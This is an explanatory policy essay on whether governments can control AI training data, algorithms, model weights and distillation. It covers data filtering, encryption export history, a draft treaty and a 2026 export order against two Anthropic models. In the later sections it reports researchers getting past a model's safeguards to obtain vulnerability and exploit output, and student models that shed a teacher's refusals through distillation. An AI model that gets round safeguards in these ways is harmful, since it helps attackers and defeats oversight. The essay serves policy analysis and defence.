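It is also unclear how much data the controls would have to cover. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers it an open question whether controlling data on human pathogens would be enough. Some experts suspect that developers could build models with similar abilities from unrelated or widely available data. If they are right, narrow controls would achieve little, and broadening them would burden much of ordinary biology research. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) instead proposes checking who uses the finished tools, which would be possible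 even if the data were already public.

### Filtering the training set

A developer can also remove hazardous material from its own training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes open-weight models safer. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, using 550 billion tokens per model. By the usual formula, each run took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

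The researchers trained one model on the unfiltered text. For another, they dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which removed 8.4 per cent of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent from a short final phase. For a third, a small AI classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final phase and cleared nearly half of them, so the share removed in that phase fell to 5.0 per cent. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the compute used for training.

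The researchers tested the models on public questions about biology that is relevant to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second format in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance. They also scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, but did about as well on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

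The filtered models also held up well when the researchers tried to teach them the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps. But the attempt took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that a determined attacker could use much more computing power. They expect good training text to be harder to get. The documents and questions they used had cost their original creators more than $200,000.

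But filtering failed when the researchers supplied the information later. They wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models each question with the abstract of its paper. Both the filtered and unfiltered models then did well. A safeguard added after training helped with this problem, but no combination of defences withstood all the attacks they tried.

A model connected to a search engine could find published papers that had been filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the search engine directly, so the model might add little. A more capable model could add more by explaining the papers and combining their findings. Filtering is therefore more useful if the most hazardous data are not public. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controls on data would make it safer to release models openly.

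The experiment used small models that were weaker than other open models of the same size, and it tested them with multiple-choice questions, which measure factual knowledge, not whether someone could carry out an attack. It also doesn't show that filtering works for every kind of harm. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

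A government could require developers under its authority to filter their data. That might protect the public from misuse of their models, but it would not keep the data from a foreign developer.

### Why the total amount of data is a poor target

The content of training data often matters more than the amount, which weakens the case for capping the total quantity as a state might limit compute. Removing about 8 per cent of the documents, selected by content, left O'Brien's models without knowledge of one subject but did not harm their other abilities. Removing 8 per cent at random would probably have had little effect on either. The researchers also made up for the missing documents by repeating some of the others, and a developer subject to a cap could do the same.

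Developers can also use a computer program or an AI model to produce training examples, known as synthetic data. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any records of human games. It then beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to nil. This worked because the rules of Go determine who has won. Developers use a similar approach in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or test a program. Some developers also train on the outputs of a competitor's model.

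Synthetic data are less useful when a computer can't tell good examples from bad ones. Models trained repeatedly on their own unchecked output tend to become less accurate and less varied. O'Brien and colleagues also had trouble with synthetic text. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write false versions of hazardous biology documents, hoping to further reduce the filtered models' knowledge of such hazards. Training on the false documents often raised the models' scores instead, perhaps because it improved their general knowledge of biology.

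A state has little hope of limiting the supply of mathematics problems or programming exercises. Laboratory measurements are harder to replace because someone has to do the experiment, though even in biology, software can predict a protein's shape from its published sequence. Bloomfield and colleagues include such predicted structures in BDL-1, so their scheme already has to deal with some synthetic data.

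### Checking what a model learned from

Any rule about training data also needs a way to check compliance, and the datasets are too large for inspectors to read. Each of O'Brien's models was trained on 550 billion tokens, or roughly 400 billion words. At 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need more than 13,000 years to read them. Inspectors would have to rely on samples and automated filters, which make mistakes.

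They would also need the developer to hand over the right dataset. Several leading developers had said publicly that they filtered their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a summary can easily omit a small hazardous collection.

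Questioning a finished model does not reliably show which documents it was trained on. The model could have learned the same fact from many different documents, and tests for whether a particular document was in the training data have worked poorly on large language models. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest putting hidden markers in sensitive datasets to help officials trace leaks, but say it is still difficult to make markers in genetic data survive editing.

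A developer could instead file a digital fingerprint of its dataset before training, and save copies of the weights as training progressed. An inspector could then repeat a short stretch of the run and check whether it produced the same weights. A match would be good evidence that the developer had used the declared data at that stage, but the developer could still have added other data later.

A rival state is unlikely to allow such inspections. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that secret or state-controlled datasets make it hard for outsiders to judge what a biological model can do. A government can at least estimate a rival's chip supply from factory output and sales records, as Epoch AI does.

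### The case for governing data anyway

Some researchers think governments have neglected data. In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) accept that data are easy to copy and increasingly easy to synthesise, but argue that controls at several points in the supply chain could still help reduce the risks of advanced AI. They recommend filtering, hidden markers and better security for datasets. They also want developers and data vendors to report on their datasets, and vendors to check who their customers are.

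*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) rejects the idea that the largest, most compute-intensive models are the main source of risk. It argues that data are a more durable basis for policy, partly because laws on sensitive data already apply and partly because measures of a model's abilities are hard to predict. The paper is the first in a planned series and leaves methods for testing and auditing datasets to later work.

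Biological models support this argument best, because a small model trained on the right measurements might be more dangerous than a much larger chatbot. The argument is weaker for general-purpose models, because much of what they learn comes from ordinary public text and nobody can reliably identify which documents improve skills such as planning or persuasion.

Customer checks by data vendors look more promising, particularly for expert-made tasks, because these are valuable and unpublished and a vendor usually knows who is paying. Governments could require vendors to check whether customers have hidden owners, much as BIS now expects of companies that supply chips to foreign data centres. But a customer who deceived a vendor once would have the tasks permanently. A rival could also hire its own doctors and programmers to write new tasks, which would take money and time but nothing as hard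 to replace as ASML's lithography machines.

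## Can a state control algorithms?

Algorithms are even harder to keep from a rival than data, because someone who understands a method can use it without a copy. The US government nevertheless spent more than twenty years trying to control encryption algorithms. It failed to keep the ideas secret, but weakened the products that American companies sold abroad.

### Encryption

Until the 1970s, the government did most of the encryption research in the United States. In 1976 two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the idea of public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with a key that the recipient has made public, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. Strangers can therefore write to each other in secret without first agreeing on a key. Within two years Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT developed a practical version,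 the RSA algorithm.

Fischer and colleagues recount several ways the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop encryption research from spreading. In 1977 it told an official at the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the work, that federal law gave the NSA exclusive control over such research. The official challenged the claim, and the agency settled for reviewing grant proposals. That July an NSA employee warned the IEEE, an engineers' association, that presenting encryption papers at its October conference could break the law. The conference went ahead, and MIT's lawyers overcame the NSA's objections to mailing copies of the RSA paper around the world. In 1978 the NSA turned to the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets the government forbid inventors to disclose what is in their patent applications. It had secrecy orders imposed on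 two inventors outside government, but both orders were lifted after a public outcry.

A voluntary scheme in the 1980s did a little better. The NSA invited researchers to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal. It asked for few changes and occasionally asked scientists to hold back results. But one uncooperative reader could defeat the scheme. In 1989 Xerox agreed to suppress a paper on fast encryption by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle. A reviewer who objected leaked it on the internet, and the NSA gave up.

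Export licensing had more effect. American companies could sell strong encryption at home, but they needed a licence to export it, which officials rarely granted. They therefore sold weaker versions abroad, often with keys of only 40 bits:

possible 40-bit keys = 2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12

A computer that tests 10 million keys per second can try every possible 40-bit key in about 30 hours, but would need about 10^24 years to try every 128-bit key. The US export licensing rules made foreign customers' messages easier to read as long as those customers bought American software. The NSA also used the rules to press manufacturers into weakening products at the design stage.

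This hurt Americans too. Many companies didn't want to maintain two versions of a product, so they sold the weak one everywhere. Studies in the 1990s put the sales lost to foreign competitors in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Steve Walker, a former NSA official, told Congress in 1993 that the government was "succeeding only in crippling a vital American industry's exporting ability".

Licensing could not control free software because nobody needed to sell it. Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years over a possible breach of export law and then dropped the case. By then, people all over the world were using PGP. Other opponents of the controls printed encryption algorithms in books and on T-shirts, according to *Restricting Dangerous Research*, a LessWrong post that compares past attempts to limit research.

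### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it and its source code, the version that programmers read and write. The State Department classed the code as a munition, so he would have had to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence. In 1995 he sued, arguing that the requirement was a "prior restraint", a government barrier to speech before anyone has heard it, which American courts rarely allow.

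A district court agreed that source code was speech, and in 1999 so did a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states. The panel's ruling did not extend to object code, the version that only a machine can use. The appeals court then withdrew the ruling so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did.

*Restricting Dangerous Research* treats the case as a precedent that would protect anyone who publishes an AI algorithm. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how American courts might treat limits on AI, are more cautious, noting that the decision binds no other court. In a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to teach foreign students about encryption, a different appeals court did hold in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

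The courts were only part of the reason the controls ended. Online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, and foreign companies were willing to supply it. The Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules in 1996 and loosened those rules in 1998. In January 2000, more than two decades after RSA became public, it lifted most restrictions on retail and open-source products.

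### Why most AI research needs no licence

The current American export rules largely avoid a repeat of these fights, because they leave out two kinds of information.

The first exemption covers published information, which is anything the public can obtain and pass on freely, for example from a library, an open website or a conference anyone may attend. The second covers fundamental research, which is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish, provided they have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. This exemption applies before the paper comes out, so a Chinese doctoral student in an American laboratory can work on an unpublished training method without a licence if the laboratory intends to publish it. The laboratory can lose the exemption if a sponsor has the right to block publication.

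Companies, as well as universities, can use these exemptions. Google, for example, needed no licence to publish the Transformer in 2017. The owner of an AI method can generally take it outside the export rules by publishing it, so a control on algorithms binds only owners who already want to keep their methods secret.

A secret method is controlled only if BIS has also restricted it, and BIS has listed very little AI software. In the law-review note *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) finds that the existing software controls cover only niche products whose weights are not public. She argues that officials have not imposed broader controls because they would be ineffective.

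### From a long list to one kind of software

The Commerce Department did consider far broader controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires it to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that matter to national security. Before controlling a technology, it must consider how far other countries have developed it, how the control would affect American research, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread. In November 2018 the department asked for comments on a list of candidates. The artificial intelligence category included neural networks, reinforcement learning, computer vision, speech processing, natural language processing and several other techniques, which together made up most of the field.

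Much of this was already in textbooks and free software. Flynn opposed such controls in his 2020 ranking of targets, comparing general-purpose AI software to a machinist's shop where people make specialised tools. He argued that restricting the software's export would also make it harder to share within the United States, because American developers share it mostly online. Fischer and colleagues add that broad controls could have shut foreign students and researchers out of university projects.

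The first control on AI software to come out of this process, in January 2020, was much narrower. It covered software specially designed to train a neural network to analyse satellite images and similar geographic data. The rule applied only to programs that let users mark objects such as houses or vehicles through a graphical interface, standardised the samples for size, colour and rotation, trained the network on them, and then used it to find more such objects. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada.

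The rule did not cover a program without the graphical interface, or anything its author had published. The classification would have lapsed after a year, but BIS renewed it in 2021 and again in 2022. The rule could stop an American company from selling a finished product to a foreign military, but a competent foreign team could build something similar from free software and published papers.

### How China gained a say over TikTok

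China has gained more from controlling an algorithm. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, a Beijing company, to sell the American business of its video app TikTok. Two weeks later China added 23 items to its list of technologies that companies may not export without permission, including technology for recommending personalised content based on data analysis. That description fitted the system that chooses which video a TikTok user sees next, though the list did not mention TikTok. ByteDance could sell TikTok's brand and user accounts, but it now needed the Chinese government's permission to hand over the recommendation algorithm.

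The 2020 sale of TikTok fell through, partly because American courts blocked the measures meant to force it. In 2024 Congress passed a new law requiring a sale, and the algorithm was again one of the main obstacles. In September 2025 Chinese officials said the deal under discussion would license the algorithm. A joint venture controlled by non-Chinese investors took over much of the American business in January 2026. ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent, and the venture was to retrain the algorithm on American users' data. China did not keep the technology at home, but it gained a say in who received it and on what terms while it was also bargaining with Washington over tariffs and chips.

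The Chinese government succeeded where the NSA had failed largely because one company held the whole system. ByteDance ran it on its own servers, so users saw the recommended videos but not the code. Its headquarters, executives and most of its engineers were in China, so it could hardly ignore a licence requirement. A leaked copy would not have been enough for the buyers, who were well-known investors and needed both legal rights to the software and engineers who could keep it working. None of this was true of RSA, which a mathematician could learn from a few pages and program without asking anyone.

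China controlled ByteDance's product more than the ideas behind it. ByteDance engineers published a paper in 2022 on how one of the company's recommendation systems works, and the general methods are widely known. Instagram and YouTube built competing video feeds without a licence from Beijing. A government can use this kind of control to influence a sale, but not to stop a capable rival from developing an equivalent.

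### Secrecy without a licence

Researchers and companies can also keep methods secret voluntarily. Physicists did so before the US government had any rules on nuclear secrets. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others held back papers that could have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. Probably the most important one reported a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Mark and Scher quote a history of nuclear secrecy suggesting that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. The secret held because only a few people knew it and because their rivals happened to make a mistake.

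AI companies used to publish far more than they do now. In 2019 many researchers were indignant when OpenAI initially withheld one of its models over fears of misuse, even though it had released the software and much of the dataset. In 2023 OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's architecture, training method, data and compute, citing both competition and safety. Such secrecy costs the state nothing and raises no question of free speech, but companies decide what to withhold, and DeepSeek, for one, has published detailed accounts of its methods.

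Secrecy may not delay competitors for long either. OpenAI did not reveal how it had trained o1, but DeepSeek soon matched o1 with R1 and published a paper explaining its method. Once o1 was on sale, competitors knew that the approach worked and could study what the model produced. A method that a company uses only internally gives outsiders fewer clues.

Criminal law protects company secrets mainly by deterrence. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files, mostly about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputers, while secretly working with companies in China. He began copying the files in May 2022, and Google did not find out until late 2023. The conviction may deter others, but it cannot erase what anyone learned from the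 files.

Most knowledge leaves a company legally, when an employee takes another job. California, where many of the leading American developers are based, doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Non-disclosure agreements still apply, but it is hard to prove that someone has used what they remember, particularly something as simple as which experiments failed. *Restricting Dangerous Research* suggests that AI researchers often improve a new employer's models with what they learned at the last one. The same happens when researchers move between countries.

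### A treaty to limit research

The most detailed proposal for going further comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades.

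The draft first limits compute, with a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP and required approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. GPT-3, at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, would have needed approval, and DeepSeek's R1, at roughly 4 × 10^24, would have been illegal. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. At 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

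These limits would not hold for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years:

10^24 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^21 FLOP

A developer could then match a model trained at today's upper limit without asking for approval, and 16 H100s would finish the job in about three days. The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

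- better methods of training general-purpose models, if they would significantly raise capability or cut the compute required
- ways to train across scattered sites, or otherwise evade the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work, which they would have to stop. No participating country could fund, teach or publish prohibited research, or help anyone else do it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

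Inspectors would monitor researchers as well as chips. They could interview them, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think there are few enough researchers for this to be manageable. The contributor lists for six leading models add up to 2,708 people, and they estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers in all. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Whistleblowers would be entitled to asylum abroad. Inspectors would also check the methods used in approved training runs, because an unfamiliar technique could be a sign of secret research.

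The draft borrows from earlier controls. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. From 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, and the draft suggests similar incentives for AI researchers who would lose their jobs. It also cites the encryption controls as a legal precedent, but their record is a poor argument for restricting research.

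### Could anyone enforce it?

Officials would have to recognise dangerous research before they knew its results. This was easier with nuclear weapons. *Restricting Dangerous Research* points out that a censor could look for specific secrets, such as the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, and that anyone who learned them still needed large, conspicuous facilities. A paper on AI rarely contains such an obvious warning sign. Google's researchers presented the Transformer mainly as a better way to translate text, so under the draft treaty it might well have passed as research on a harmless application. The treaty body could redraw its categories after such a mistake, but people would already have read the paper.

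The draft is meant to keep the ban narrow, though it concedes that the ban may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more bluntly that because nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds lie, preventing superintelligence essentially means stopping AI research and development altogether. It was written in consultation with the same MIRI team.

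Small projects would be hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a secret effort with many researchers and chips, but admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach undetected. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) also acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Large programmes can stay hidden as well. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons in the two decades after it signed the treaty banning them. That treaty had no inspections, whereas the MIRI draft would allow up to twenty short-notice inspections a year in each country. But the draft's executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an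 inspection of itself, though both would still have their own spies and satellites.

Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to obey a ban. They don't claim it would catch everyone else, but they think that losing funding, jobs and the right to publish would greatly slow those who broke it. The two halves of the treaty would also support each other. Someone who made a secret discovery would still need many chips to exploit it, unless the discovery was so good that a handful would be enough.

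### Freedom of inquiry

In the United States, a ban on publishing AI research would face the same objection as the rules Bernstein fought. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as a prior restraint (Scher also worked on the treaty). The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It might be able to show this for instructions that let anyone build a catastrophic weapon. It would have difficulty doing so for a typical machine-learning paper, which might make training a few per cent cheaper and be dangerous only when combined with many others. Mark and Scher still think secrecy rules for AI research are sound policy, and that commercial research may receive less protection than academic work.

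Even the nuclear precedent is legally uncertain. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy was constitutional. Fischer and colleagues wrote in 2021 that many legal experts would consider a similar law for AI unconstitutional. They thought such a law was very unlikely unless security fears rose substantially.

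Other critics fear that only a global police state could enforce a long ban. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this concern to Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, who have both written about AI risk. In their view, research would move to permissive countries, and better algorithms would eventually let people build human-level AI on a personal computer.

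Scher and colleagues accept much of this reasoning but draw the opposite conclusion. They agree that governments should not monitor home computers, and want to stop the research before home computers become powerful enough to matter. They also argue that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. To prevent abuse of the treaty, they suggest narrow legal powers, joint control by several countries and transparency. Their comparison will persuade people who think superintelligence is near. For someone who thinks it is far off, or impossible with current methods, the treaty would mean decades of surveillance of scientists to prevent something that might not happen.

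The plan also depends on people doing the research. If an AI system searched for better algorithms while running on chips approved for existing models, interviews and employment records would not reveal it. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that such systems were not clearly capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much, so their draft concentrates on preventing new training runs. They warned that if governments waited until models could do this work, inspectors would also have to monitor what the models were used for, which would be harder and more intrusive, and might be impossible.

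## Do copied models and model outputs get around chip controls?

Chip controls make it harder to train a model. They do much less against someone who obtains a model that another developer has already trained, or who trains another model on its answers, because much of the computation has already been done on the original developer's chips.

Suppose a developer uses 29,000 H100s to train a model whose weights fill two terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory:

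chips needed to hold the weights = 2,000 ÷ 80 = 25

Four servers with eight chips each would be enough, with some room for users' text. A thief with 32 smuggled H100s could therefore run a model that took about 900 times as many chips to train. Serving millions of customers would take far more chips, but an intelligence agency or a gang of hackers doesn't need to do that.

Helen Toner, who leads CSET and was on OpenAI's board until 2023, told senators in April 2026 that model weights are widely considered the most important secret for AI companies to protect. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she calls stealing several terabytes "non-trivial but possible" and says a thief could also modify the model and build on it. The thefts she lists involved other secrets. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned about its methods, and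 in April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

### The control on closed weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control weights directly through the AI Diffusion Rule, which would also have set chip quotas for most countries. The rule required a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights secret) if training had taken more than 10^26 FLOP. Companies based in the United States and its closest allies would have been exempt in most places.

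The rule did not cover open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model that was less powerful than the best open-weight one, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. The rule would therefore have covered fewer closed models whenever someone published a stronger open-weight model. For example, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, American companies would have become free to export any closed model that K3 surpassed.

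This control would mainly have affected companies that wanted to install their models in foreign data centres. It could have kept weights out of badly guarded ones, but thieves would have ignored the licence requirement. The threshold also left out some capable models, such as DeepSeek's R1, which took about a twenty-fifth of the threshold compute to train.

The Trump administration dropped the whole rule, including this control, in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, according to Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. BIS noted in its formal repeal of November 2026 that the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

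### The order against Fable and Mythos

By then the Trump administration had used export law against a model more drastically. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that look for software weaknesses to repair.

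Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The order applied worldwide, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow flaw.

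More time would have helped only a little. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that customers need little more than an email address to open an account and can easily disguise their location. The order also did not stop an American from asking Fable a question and forwarding the answer abroad.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company, in a private "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for an item because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Just Security notes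 that BIS had sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment. But Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier export control on a particular frontier model, according to its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The second provision fits the order badly because it concerns only a short list of countries, while the order made no distinction between, for example, a Canadian accountant and a Russian intelligence officer.

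It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model is an export. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Under BIS's advice on cloud services from 2009, 2011 and 2014, such remote use is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology does not release it. But the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), considered the government's authority plausible. He has suggested that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if someone needed them to develop a controlled item. Lutnick's order, though, named the models, not any particular answers.

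On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order. The government withdrew the order a week later.

### Why the government backed down

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick gave two reasons in his final letter. BIS had reassessed the risk of diversion, and Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on releasing future models, and disclose malicious use. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the requirement back.

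Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than the earlier safeguards did.

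When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and two weaker American models found the same vulnerabilities and could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong incentive to play the problem down. If the results are right, the order did not keep anything in Amazon's report from Chinese military intelligence, which could have used a Chinese model.

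Four members of the House, two from each party, had already asked the Commerce Department whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether it had tested all the models by the same standard (Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order reflected the government's own assessment of the risks. He also said that the order had not gone through the review by other departments that a licence application gets, and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

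The order could take effect within hours because one American company ran the model on servers it controlled. Nobody could do the same to an open-weight model. BIS has no authority over what Moonshot publishes, and American export rules generally exempt published information anyway.

The episode may influence companies even if no court upholds the legal theory. Kessler told the committee that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored a new voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default.

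### How distillation works

The *Harvard Law Review* essay predicts that the government will argue that access to a model amounts to an export because of distillation, in which a customer who never sees the weights trains a competing model on the answers. The essay argues that the comparison with software does not help the government. Programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, but showing object code to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

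Developers call the model that gives the answers the teacher and the one that learns from them the student. In a typical case, the student's developer:

1. trains a model in the usual way on a large amount of text
2. collects or writes questions that call for a particular skill, such as programming
3. sends them to the teacher and saves the answers
4. discards bad answers, for example by running the code to see if it works
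5. trains the student further on the remaining questions and answers, so that it becomes more likely to produce similar ones.

In the version Google researchers introduced in 2015, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as its final choice. If a teacher gives a 90 per cent probability that an animal in a photo is a dog, 9 per cent a wolf and 1 per cent a cat, the student also learns that dogs look more like wolves than like cats. Customers of a closed language model usually get only the finished text, so their student models need more examples to learn as much. Anyone using an open-weight teacher can see all the probabilities and does not need an account with its developer.

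A teacher model can also write practice problems or grade the student model's attempts at them. The grades serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training favours the attempts that scored well.

Distillation is a normal part of AI development. Google distils its smaller Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics often distil commercial models for research. The American companies object when a competitor distils their models, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build rival ones.

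### What a student can learn

A paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in November 2024 shows how little computing power the last step can take. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model with about 72 billion weights. If the average example was 2,000 tokens long, one pass through them took:

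6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (10,750 × 2,000) ≈ 9 × 10^18 FLOP

One H100 could do that in less than seven hours. But Alibaba had first trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, which by the same formula takes almost 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or more than 800,000 times as much computation. The distilled answers taught the model to use its existing knowledge better, but could not have replaced that knowledge.

Toner also argues, more generally, that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, mainly by supplying data, but can't copy a whole model. The student learns about the tasks its developer thought to ask about and may do badly on others. A small student may also be unable to do everything a much larger teacher can. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's next breakthrough.

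A student doesn't necessarily inherit its teacher's safeguards either, because the student's developer may not send the teacher harmful requests or may discard its refusals. Anthropic warns that dangerous abilities could spread this way, particularly if the developer publishes the student's weights. The risk is real but not specific to distillation, because safeguards in any published model offer little protection, as the $200 attack on Llama 2 Chat showed.

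### Sixteen million exchanges

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges | Main skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
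| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Using tools, programming, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming, using tools |

MiniMax accounted for roughly four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for only about 1 per cent. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

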